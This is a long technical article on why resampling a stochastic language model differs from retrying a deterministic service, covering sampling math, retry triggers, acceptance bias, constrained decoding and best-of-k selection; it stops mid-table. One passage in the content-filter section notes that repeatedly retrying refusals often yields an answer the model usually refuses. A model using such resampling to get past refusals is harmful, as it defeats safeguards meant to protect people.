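# Why resampling a stochastic language model differs from retrying a deterministic service

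## What a retry assumes and how a language model produces an answer

In software, to retry is to send a request again after an attempt has failed, or after the caller has judged that it failed. Programs that depend on network services retry constantly, usually out of their users' sight. Retrying assumes that any successful reply is as good as any other, though engineers rarely need to say so. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, break this assumption. They generate text piece by piece from a probability distribution, so a second call produces a new answer, which may contain a different plan.

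Suppose a banking app requests an account balance from a server. The server reads 500 dollars from its database and replies, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The app repeats the request and gets 500 dollars. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses the example of a customer-support agent, a program that repeatedly requests the next step from an LLM and carries it out. A customer disputes a refund. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, and the model generates a call to the tool that looks up the order. The connection drops again before the reply arrives, so the program repeats the request word for word. This time the model generates a call that escalates the case to a human. Neither reply is an error, but how the customer's case is handled depends on which one gets through.

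### Why programs retry

Networked systems rarely fail all at once. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from the Amazon Builders' Library, distinguishes partial failures, in which some percentage of requests still succeed, from transient failures, in which requests fail for a short time. In both cases, the same request often succeeds on a second attempt. The first attempt may have failed because a connection dropped, a host was briefly unhealthy, or a service rejected requests when too many arrived at once. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers that such failures are not caused by a fault in the request.

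A lost reply is harder to handle. When a request times out, the server may never have received it, or may have completed the work and sent a reply that never arrived. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that a timeout does not mean that side effects haven't happened. Repeating a balance inquiry does little harm, but repeating a payment could charge the customer twice. Some services therefore accept an identifier (an idempotency key) that lets them recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice.

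Client libraries can retry some failed requests automatically. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes retry rules that developers can switch on in AWS's software development kits, the libraries through which programs call its services. Under these rules, the library retries after a broken connection or a "service unavailable" error, following a short random wait, but does not retry a request that fails validation. By default it makes at most three attempts in all, and the application receives either a successful response or a final error. For generative models, Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* says that Google's Python library automatically retries timeouts, rate limits and server errors up to four times. A developer who has never written a retry loop may therefore already be resampling a model, depending on where the first attempt failed. If the service rejected the request before the model ran,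 the retry produces the first draw, meaning one answer generated from the model's distribution. If the model answered but the reply was lost, the retry produces a second draw.

### Deterministic, idempotent, stateless

A request is usually considered safe to repeat if it is idempotent. In *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), the standard for the web's transfer protocol, Fielding (2022) defines a request method as idempotent if "the intended effect on the server of multiple identical requests" is the same as the effect of one. Read-only methods are idempotent, as are PUT, which replaces a record, and DELETE. POST, which is used for form submissions and much else, is not guaranteed to be idempotent. Clients should not repeat a POST automatically unless they can determine that the particular request is idempotent or that the first one never took effect. The definition covers only the intended effect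 on the server. Fielding notes that a repeated request may bring a different response, and that a server may still log each request separately.

A deterministic service returns the same output whenever the input and the state are the same. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice leaves the same state as performing it once. A deterministic operation may not be idempotent. For example, an instruction to add ten dollars to an account is deterministic, but sending it twice adds twenty. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion leaves the disk unchanged, though the second reply may report that there was nothing to delete.

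People often confuse both with statelessness. HTTP is stateless, in Fielding's definition, because the recipient can understand each request in isolation. A server can use a stateless protocol even if its database changes constantly.

A model call meets two of these three conditions, but in ordinary use it is not deterministic. It is stateless when the program sends the whole conversation every time, as it does with the interface in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. It is also idempotent in substance. Although the request is sent as a POST, a caller who wants only text is not asking for any change on the server. Under the standard's criterion, a client that knows this may repeat the call freely.

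That cannot be the whole problem, though, because ordinary services return changing data too. One of Fielding's examples of a web resource is the current weather in Laguna Beach. Similarly, if a payment clears between two balance inquiries, the first reply may be 500 dollars and the second 480, but the retry still works. A retry requires successful replies to be interchangeable, so that the caller can act on whichever one arrives and be no worse off. Both balances describe the same account at different times, and the later one is, if anything, more useful. By contrast, when a model proposes looking up an order, the call creates a decision about the refund rather than retrieving one that already existed on the server. A second call creates another decision, and both are equally the model's answer.

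Whether two answers are interchangeable depends on what the caller does with them. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in surface form from variation in action. Two differently worded apologies will serve most customers equally well, while an order lookup and an escalation have different consequences. Conventional servers can have the same problem. One that shuffles a deck and deals a hand of cards would deal a new hand on every retry, and the hands would not be interchangeable to a player.

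### One model call, step by step

The source of the second answer lies in how the model produces text. A tokenizer first cuts the context, meaning all the text given to the model for this call, into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model runs the tokens through its layers and arrives at a list of numbers, h, for the last position. Through a mechanism called attention, h also carries information from the earlier positions. The model then compares h with a learned vector wᵢ for every entry in the vocabulary, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and so gives each possible next token a score, or logit:

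zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Nothing random has happened so far. The scores can be negative and do not sum to one, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A separate routine, the decoder, then selects a token. When it samples, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, lays the probabilities end to end along that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains u. It appends the token to the context, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

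Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and would begin calls to look up the order, escalate the case and deny the request, respectively. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 6.69 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. The decoder picks the lookup if the random number u is 0.30 and the escalation if it is 0.70. The chance that two independent draws agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.240 + 0.197 + 0.004, or about 44%, so a retry at this point in the text is more likely than not to begin a different tool call.

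Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores before softmax applies. In a toy case from Hydari and Iqbal, the top token has a clear lead, with a score of 2.5 against 1.35 for the runner-up. The top token's probability is 0.45 at temperature 2, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. Temperature has much less effect on a near tie. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, halving the temperature moves the probabilities only to 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01, and two draws still agree only about half the time. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, describes temperature as the amount of randomness "injected" into the response. This is imprecise, because temperature reshapes the distribution and the randomness comes from the draw. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, cut off the less likely tokens before the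 draw.

The softmax formula is undefined at temperature zero because it divides by the temperature. Software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token at every step and uses no random number. In the example, greedy decoding yields the lookup every time, by a margin of 0.1. On a hosted service, even greedy decoding may give different results between calls, because tiny numerical differences can reorder nearly tied scores. Some models no longer offer the option. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

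### A draw and a fixed function

For a whole answer Y, all these steps condense into one line:

Y ~ P(Y | context)

This reads: Y is a draw from the distribution of answers that the context defines, given the model and its decoding settings. The numbers behind the draw are only pseudo-random, however. The generator is an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers. Hold its internal state R constant, together with the model's weights, the context, the decoding settings and the numerical environment (the hardware, the software and the order in which they carry out the arithmetic), and the same answer becomes a fixed function:

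Y = f(context, R)

Both descriptions are correct. Hydari and Iqbal compare the situation to a Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists describe in probabilities but can rerun exactly from its seed. Their script loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, on an ordinary processor, gives both the same seed, and checks that the sampled token sequences match.

A retry that reused the random state in an unchanged environment would therefore recover the lost answer exactly, but ordinary retries do not reuse it. The documentation for LangChain, a framework for building applications on models, lists a random seed as the default for Google's models and describes a fixed seed as a best effort. OpenAI promised in its guide to the seed setting that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the request parameters and a fingerprint of the server configuration all matched. Its current reference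 marks both seed and fingerprint as deprecated. Microsoft warns that some variability is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere, another model provider, still tells customers that the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, though a model update may invalidate the seed. Most callers cannot reliably use the fixed function that exists in principle, so in practice a repeated call is a new draw.

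### How agreement shrinks with length

A 44% chance of agreement is low for a single token, because much of any text is nearly determined by what comes before it. Once a model has generated the first half of a tool's name, for example, little but the second half can follow. But two answers are identical only if they match at every position, and the chances multiply. If two draws that have agreed so far agree on the next token 99% of the time, they agree throughout 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This assumption is generous, since with two candidate tokens, 99% agreement requires the more likely one to have about 99.5% of the probability. If agreement rises to 99.9% per token, the chance of identical answers is 82% over 200 tokens but only about 14% over 2,000. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can easily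 reach such lengths, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that differences between their reasoning traces may simply reflect sampling over a longer chain of tokens.

Most programs don't need identical text, so these percentages overstate how often a retry changes anything important. Many of the differences will be in phrasing, but even these can affect the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the context for all later tokens. For example, an opening sentence that mentions the customer's frustration may make an escalation more likely several lines later.

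### From an answer to an agent's run

An agent places the model call inside a second loop. In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal, a round begins with a state S: the goal, the conversation, any stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. From this the program builds a context and obtains an output Y from the model. It parses Y into an action A, a tool carries out the action and returns an observation O, and the program adds the result to the state, from which it builds the next context:

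S → Y → A → O → S′

In the refund dispute, a lookup adds the order record to the context, so the next model call starts from the facts of the order. An escalation instead adds a confirmation that a human has the case. A difference of only a few tokens can also matter. A data-analysis agent that filters a database by status = 'active' in one run and by status IN ('active', 'pending') in the next may go on to analyse a different set of customers.

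Token sampling is only one place where variation enters this loop. Hydari and Iqbal arrange the possibilities in six layers:

| Layer | What varies | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The next token, and so the output | The same model, context, decoder and random state |
| Model computation and serving | The scores, before any sampling | Control of numerical routines, model version and batching; a seed usually does not suffice |
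| State and context construction | The text that the model receives, including retrieved documents and memory | Freezing or replaying the constructed context |
| Parsing and orchestration | The action or control path that the program derives from the output | The same parser, validation rules, application state and timing |
| Tool and environment response | The observation that comes back | Snapshots, mock tools or recorded tool outputs |
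| Workflow or business consequence | The refund, the customer's routing, the code patch | Nothing directly; operators can only trace, govern and measure whole runs |

The last row is more a result of the other five than a separate source, and Hydari and Iqbal insist on keeping sources apart from consequences. Retries belong to the fourth layer, since the program around the model decides when to make them, but they also affect the first two because each retry triggers a new draw, possibly on a server with a different load. They can affect the third layer too. If the program rebuilds the context before retrying, by searching for documents again or inserting the current time, the model receives a different input and the new draw comes from a different distribution.

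Once two runs have taken different actions, they don't need further randomness to remain different. One context now contains an order record and the other a handover to a human, so the runs could diverge more with every round even under greedy decoding on a perfectly repeatable machine.

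## When a retry favours some answers over others

In the refund dispute, the program retried because a connection had dropped, which had nothing to do with what the model had written. Other failures depend on the answer. A long answer may run past a time limit, and an elaborate one may contain a syntax error that a simple one avoids. A program that retries after such failures discards some kinds of answer more often than others, so the answers it uses are distributed differently from those the model generates.

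### The acceptance formula

Let P(y) be the probability that the model generates answer y from a given context. Let a(y) be the chance that y, once drawn, reaches the program and passes whatever check the program applies. A single attempt then produces an accepted y with probability P(y)a(y). Adding this up over all possible answers gives the chance that an attempt succeeds at all:

Z = Σ P(y)a(y)

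Suppose the program sends the same request until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt is an independent draw. It ends up with y if the first attempt produces an accepted y, or if the first attempt fails and the second produces one, and so on:

P(y)a(y) + (1 − Z)P(y)a(y) + (1 − Z)²P(y)a(y) + …

The terms form a geometric series. Since 1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + … equals 1/Z, the sum is:

P(y | accepted) = P(y)a(y) / Σ P(y′)a(y′)

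This procedure is called rejection sampling. If a(y) is the same for every answer, it cancels, and the accepted answer has the same distribution as a first draw. Otherwise, the distribution shifts towards the answers that are more likely to be accepted.

Suppose an agent chooses a short plan with probability 0.6 and a long plan with probability 0.4. The short plan always finishes, while the long plan times out three times in four. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, of which the long plan contributes 0.1. The long plan therefore produces 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, of accepted answers, although the agent chooses it in 40% of attempts.

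Limiting the number of attempts doesn't reduce this shift. A program that gives up after three attempts gets no answer in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases, but the long plan still makes up 14% of the answers it gets. That share is the same with no retries. Out of 100 requests sent once, about 60 return the short plan, 10 the long plan and 30 an error. Retrying until success replaces those 30 errors with roughly 26 more short plans and 4 more long ones. So the time limit causes the bias, and retrying removes the errors that would have revealed it.

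The formula assumes every attempt draws from the same distribution. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) distinguishes a static retry, which resends the same prompt, from an informed retry, which adds the failed output and an error message. An informed retry changes the context and therefore the distribution, so the formula applies only to each attempt separately. The formula also assumes the draws vary. If decoding were perfectly repeatable, a static retry would produce the same malformed answer every time.

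### What triggers the retry

| Trigger | How far generation had got | Answers that a retry favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Not started | None |
| Connection lost during generation | Part of an answer | Shorter ones, slightly |
| Time limit | Part of an answer, or a complete one that came too late | Faster ones, which are usually shorter |
| Token cap | An answer cut off at the cap | Shorter ones |
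| Malformed output | A complete answer | Those that the model rarely formats badly |
| Content filter on the request | Not started | None, because the retry fails too |
| Content filter on the answer | Part or all of an answer | Those that pass the filter |
| Reply lost after generation | A complete answer | None, but two answers now exist |

A retry after a rate limit is the simplest case, because it produces the first draw and discards no earlier answer. Anthropic's *Python SDK* documentation lists rate limits, connection errors and server errors among the failures that the client library retries twice by default.

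Connection errors are neutral only if they occur before generation starts or are no more likely during a long answer than a short one. If connections drop at a steady rate of 1% a minute, a one-minute answer gets through 99% of the time and a ten-minute answer only about 90%. Anthropic also warns that some networks drop idle connections. This is a particular risk for long requests without streaming, because the server sends nothing until the whole answer is ready.

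#### Time limits

Time limits favour short answers more directly, because every extra token takes time. Server load also affects speed, so the same plan may finish on one attempt and time out on the next, as in the example above. Anthropic's library waits ten minutes by default and then retries, but developers often choose much shorter limits. *Failure semantics for AI agents*, in the documentation for Conductor (software that runs multi-step programs and restarts failed steps), gives an example configuration with a 60-second limit and three retries.

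SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* describes a client library that does not retry when a reply takes too long, because the server may have processed the request and a second one could double the bill. SoftwareMill says its rules match those of the official OpenAI and Anthropic libraries, but according to Anthropic's documentation, its libraries retry timed-out requests twice.

Some of the clearest evidence that time limits favour short answers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own scored attempts at many tasks. *T1* (2026) is a project that trains agents to work in a command-line terminal. To save time, its scheduler launches more attempts than it needs, keeps the first full batch to finish and cancels the rest. In one measured step it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. Completion time depends on the task and on the agent's behaviour, so this rule can favour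 faster tasks even when the scheduler launches them in random order. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, similarly describes shorter sequences finishing first and dominating the early training batches. Its developers can discard some of these to compensate. Both systems selected answers by completion time, as a time limit does, although neither was retrying failed calls.

Memory limits can also favour some approaches over others. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistical modelling task for which some models first install a large set of data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container running the agent crashes during installation, before the agent writes any solution code. Other models avoid the problem by implementing the mathematics with Python's standard library. If a single model instead varied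 between the two approaches from run to run, restarting its crashed runs would make the standard-library approach look more common than it was.

#### Token caps

Under a token cap, if answers differ only in length, a(y) is one up to the cap and zero beyond it, so a longer answer is never accepted, however many times the request is retried.

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. With a cap of 512 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, the model finished only 37.4% of the problems. It got 99.0% of those right, compared with 31.8% of the problems where the cap cut it off. A program that kept only finished answers would therefore have answers to about a third of the problems, almost all of them correct. With written reasoning turned off, the model solved 93.1% of all the problems under the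 same cap, so it could solve most of those it had failed to finish. Nie and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their figures show how a cap selects among problems, rather than among several answers to the same problem.

Average length is a poor guide to which model will hit a token limit more often. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), the open-weight model GPT-oss used far fewer tokens per question than Qwen3-Thinking on tests of preferences, yet it exceeded the 8,192-token limit more often because its answer lengths varied more. It appeared particularly prone to getting stuck in loops. Discarding a looping answer is useful, so a retry's bias towards short answers isn't always harmful. But all three reasoning models hit the limit most often when sorting items by several criteria, probably because that task needed the most explicit reasoning.

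A program may not detect that an answer hit the cap. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, such an answer arrives as a successful response, with a field that gives the reason generation stopped. Anthropic recommends raising the cap or continuing the answer. Both avoid favouring short answers, which a retry under the same cap would do. A parser may also fail to detect the truncation. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search methods, a model acting as a judge hit its cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses that still parsed successfully. Elsewhere in the study, raising a cap in steps cut the share of truncated answers from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, which suggests that problem difficulty mattered at least as much as the cap.

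#### Malformed output and content filters

When a model's output is malformed, the program must call the model again to get a new answer. The workflow engine Conductor treats a model call as successful even if the answer is not valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. The next step then fails and may retry with the same bad input, without calling the model again. The developer has to add a validation step that sends the workflow back to the model. Temporal, another workflow engine, advertises the ability to "retry until a probabilistic LLM returns valid data" on its page *The orchestrator for AI applications*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes up to two further requests when a response indicates a tool call but doesn't contain one.

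Retrying malformed answers tends to favour simple plans. If the model formats each field correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a plan with five fields parses about 95% of the time and one with 50 fields about 60% of the time. Retrying can therefore change how often each plan gets used, even though the parser checks only the format.

Content filters may act on the request or on the answer. Temporal's *AI Engineering Patterns* warns that content policy errors returned with HTTP status 400 (bad request) will never succeed on retry. But a filter that acts on the answer may block one draw and let the next through. Refusals by the model can also vary between draws. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, ten independent attempts will produce at least one answer 65% of the time. A program that retries refusals as if they were failures will therefore often get an answer that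 the model usually refuses to give.

Anthropic's interface also returns a refusal as a successful response, so an ordinary retry rule does not apply to it. Anthropic notes that a refusal can interrupt an answer partway through, and that the customer then pays for the tokens already generated. In its guide to stop reasons, Anthropic advises developers to retry on a fallback model. This changes P(y) itself, because the new answer comes from another model's distribution.

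#### A reply that was generated but lost

In another case that Conductor describes, a worker (a program that carries out steps for the workflow engine) receives the model's answer but cannot report it because the network has failed. When its time limit passes, the engine assigns the step again. The customer pays for the tokens twice, and there are now two answers, as in the refund dispute. The two answers have the same distribution if the network failure was unrelated to the first answer, but anyone who looks up the first answer in the worker's log may find a plan that the program never used.

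Conductor suggests storing model responses in the worker. A repeated step can then return the stored answer instead of drawing a new one, so the retry behaves like the repeated balance inquiry. Without this storage, a program might use whichever answer arrives first, which would again favour the faster one.

### Retrying compared with constraining the output

Developers can also prevent the model from generating malformed output. They write a grammar, a set of rules defining which strings are valid. At every step, the decoder sets the probability of any token that could not lead to a valid string to zero and rescales the rest. This technique, grammar-constrained decoding, needs no retries for syntax, as long as generation runs to completion. However, *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that it produces a different distribution of answers than retrying until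 the output is valid.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that generates five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. A program that retries until it gets a valid string is equally likely to return any of these 17 strings, so 00000 has a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Grammar-constrained decoding allows either value for the first digit, so that digit is 0 half the time. The only valid string that begins with 0 is 00000, so its probability rises to 1/2.

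To match the distribution that retrying produces, the decoder would have to choose each token in proportion to

P(next token | text so far) × c(text so far + next token)

where c is the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid string. After an initial 0, c is 1/16, and after an initial 1 it is one. Multiplying both by the model's equal probabilities gives odds of 1 to 16, and hence 1/17 for 00000. Grammar-constrained decoding treats c as one whenever any valid completion exists, however unlikely it is.

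Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. When they enforced the same grammar by masking tokens, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the grammar forced every string that started with 0 to end in 0.

Retrying preserves the relative probabilities of valid strings, but it can take many attempts. In the binary example, 17 of the 32 strings are valid, so retrying needs just under two attempts on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee on how many samples a program must reject before it finds a valid one. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier samples to improve its estimates of c. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model in advance to estimate c from the state of the parser. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long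 as ordinary masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, Özgü and colleagues' method also came four to five times closer than masking, on average, to the distribution that retrying would give.

Developers do not always want that distribution. Suppose a model is equally likely to look up an order or escalate a case, but formats lookups correctly 99% of the time and escalations only 60% of the time. Retrying until the output parses reduces the share of escalations from 50% to about 38%. If the errors occur after the tool's name, grammar-constrained decoding leaves the share at 50%, since it corrects the syntax after the model has chosen the tool. Constrained decoding can therefore better preserve the odds of the model's plans, even though retrying preserves the relative odds of individual valid strings.

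### Retries inside retries

A program may retry at several levels without its developer intending it. If a client library makes three attempts and then reports an error, a workflow engine around it may run the whole step again. With three attempts at each level, one step can make nine model calls. *Retry Semantics*, in the documentation for deepagent-temporal, a library for running agents on Temporal, calls this the "double-retry problem" and warns that Temporal's default policy sets no limit on retries.

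The total number of model calls depends on whether each setting counts retries or attempts. Anthropic's default of two retries means three attempts, and the four retries in Google's library mean five. An engine that makes three attempts, each through Google's library, could therefore call the model 15 times. The deepagent-temporal setting counts attempts, so a value of one turns retries off, whereas a client library needs a value of zero to do the same.

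If every level retries for the same reasons, nesting leaves the distribution of accepted answers unchanged and makes a final error rarer. In the example with short and long plans, the chance of getting no answer falls from 2.7% after three attempts to about 0.002% after nine. But levels often apply different checks. If the client library retries timeouts and the workflow engine retries parsing errors, an answer must pass both checks, and a plan that is both slow and hard to format is more likely to fail each of them. A shared deadline also favours faster answers. If all the attempts must finish within five minutes and the first two take four minutes in total, the third can return only an answer that takes less than a minute.

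Developers can avoid most of these problems by retrying at one level only. deepagent-temporal recommends leaving retries of model calls to the client library and limiting the workflow engine to one attempt. Temporal recommends the reverse in its example code for OpenAI's models, with retries turned off in the client. The second arrangement makes the selection easier to see, because the engine's history records every attempt the engine makes but not retries inside the client library.

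### Default values after the last failure

When every attempt has failed, a program can report an error or substitute a default value. The substitute adds an answer that the model never generated. If the program makes k attempts and then uses the default d, the probability that it ends up with d is:

[1 − (1 − Z)ᵏ] × P(d)a(d)/Z + (1 − Z)ᵏ

The first part covers cases where the model generated d and the program accepted it, and the second covers cases where every attempt failed. The two look the same in the data unless the program records which one happened.

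In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used a default of this kind in a simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players either cooperate or pursue their own gain. They compared nine models with human players arranged in networks. In each round, every agent had to return a JSON object with the choice GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect). If the server failed or the output didn't parse, the program tried up to ten times before recording GREEN and noting the error.

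The study measured how often agents cooperated, so every default to cooperation would have raised the result. In one of the main simulations, agents cooperated 29.1% of the time. If 5% of the choices had been defaults and the rest had followed that rate, the measured rate would have been 32.6%. Defaults would also have affected the next round, because each agent receives its neighbours' previous choices. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that formatting errors, when they occurred, were much more common in the first round. Defaults could therefore have exaggerated the early decline in cooperation that the study compared with human behaviour.

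They saw no parsing failures in Llama 4, the model they used for the main experiments, so formatting errors do not explain those results. The comparison of all nine models is less certain. With ten attempts, a model that fails half the time reaches the default in about one in a thousand choices, but one that fails 90% of the time reaches it in about 35%. Any distortion would therefore be concentrated in the models least able to follow the format, making them appear more cooperative than they were.

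*Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a study of models playing the social deduction game Werewolf, replaced invalid choices at night with a random available option, invalid statements with silence, and invalid votes with abstentions. Random choices avoid favouring a fixed option, but they make a player look less consistent. Silence can affect the game too, because the other players were told that the player had said nothing.

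A program that reports the failure avoids these distortions. Anthropic's software for building agents, for example, returns a distinct error when the model runs out of attempts to produce output in a required structure, so a researcher can count these failures separately from the model's choices.

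## Retrying until a check passes as selection from k attempts

A time limit or a parser may reject an answer for reasons unrelated to its correctness, but developers also retry because an answer is wrong. For example, when a coding agent's patch fails a unit test, the program requests another. The purpose of this kind of retry is selection. The program makes up to k attempts and uses a check to choose one, a method researchers call best of k. This can raise accuracy a great deal, though usually by less than the simplest formula predicts.

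### Independent attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on every attempt, and the check accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of getting at least one correct answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt passes independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one passes is 30% for one attempt, 66% for three and 83% for five. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if every earlier attempt has failed. A program that stops at its first success, or after k attempts, makes [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]/p attempts on average, or about 2.8 when p = 0.3 and k = 5.

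The share of tasks with at least one correct answer among k attempts is known as coverage, or pass@k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, using 250 independent attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, at a time when the best system solved 43% in a single attempt. Attempts counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's unit tests. A developer with a new bug has no tests written for the eventual fix, and would need some other way to find the correct patch among the 250.

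If researchers make only k attempts per task, their estimate of pass@k is noisy. Brown and colleagues used a standard formula that makes better use of the data. They made N attempts at each task, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N would include at least one correct answer:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The overall score is the average of these estimates over all the tasks.

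### Keeping the first accepted attempt or ranking them all

A program can stop at the first attempt that passes, or it can finish all k attempts and choose the one with the highest score. If the check is perfect, both methods find a correct answer whenever one of the k attempts is correct, and stopping early takes fewer attempts. If the check is sometimes wrong, the two methods can select different answers.

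Stopping at the first attempt that passes requires only a check that accepts or rejects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that this gives the same chance of a correct answer as finishing all k attempts and picking at random from those that passed. In Iyengar's simulations of competitive programming tasks, stopping early had about the same success rate while spending 5–25% less.

Ranking needs a score, such as the number of unit tests passed or a rating from a reward model, a model trained to judge answers. A score gives more information than a pass or fail, but ranking also favours wrong answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose that, on one task, 60% of answers are correct and score 8, 35% are wrong and score 5, and 5% are wrong but score 10. The top-scoring answer is correct if at least one attempt scores 8 and none scores 10, which has probability 0.95ᵏ − 0.35ᵏ. This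 is 60% for one attempt and 81% for three, but it falls back to 60% for ten and to 36% for twenty. If the program instead kept the first answer to score at least 8, about 92% of the answers it accepted would be correct for any k.

Neither method is always better. Iyengar compared them using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, while having language-model judges accept or reject each answer gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, choosing by the same score gave about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46–49%.

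The benefits of ranking often level off early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by k = 10. Brown and colleagues found a similar plateau on mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with majority voting or a reward model improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had generated a correct answer to nearly every problem, but these methods often failed to select it.

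### When tasks differ in difficulty

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ applies to a single task. It overstates the gain if p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, and a model solves each with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard, and it solves each with probability 0.1. One attempt per task solves 50% of them on average. Three attempts solve 99.9% of the easy tasks and 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. Applying the formula to the average probability of 0.5 overestimates this, giving 1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%.

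The gap arises because the tasks left unsolved after each attempt are mostly hard. After the first attempt, 90% of the unsolved tasks are hard, so a second attempt solves 18% of them. After the second, almost 99% are hard, and a third attempt solves 11% of those left. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

Measured results show the same pattern. Yang (2026) gives figures in *Why Retrying Fails* for two coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, that started every attempt from scratch. Iyengar gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems, calculated from each problem's success rate.

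| System | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5 | 87% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5 | 79% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, which explains most of its shortfall. Sarkar and Baichoo found a similar split when they selected the best-scoring of 64 answers. About three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was correct came from differences between questions, and the rest came from chance variation on the same question.

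Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of switching to another model. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Dividing the attempts between them raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent. Iyengar also looked at 175 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by human developers, and found 26 issues that no system solved.

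### Checks that accept wrong answers

Unit tests cover only some inputs, and models acting as judges make mistakes. Let t be the share of correct answers that the check accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and it is both correct and accepted with probability tp. Iyengar shows that a program allowed k attempts ends up with a correct answer with probability:

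(tp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on k. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. On a single task, more retries therefore make the program more likely to accept an answer without changing the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

Over a mixture of tasks, the share that is correct falls as k grows. Suppose a check accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On tasks with p = 0.5, 91% of accepted answers are correct. On tasks with p = 0.05, only 34% are. With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the results are:

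| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct accepted answer | Tasks with a wrong accepted answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 7.3% | 79% |
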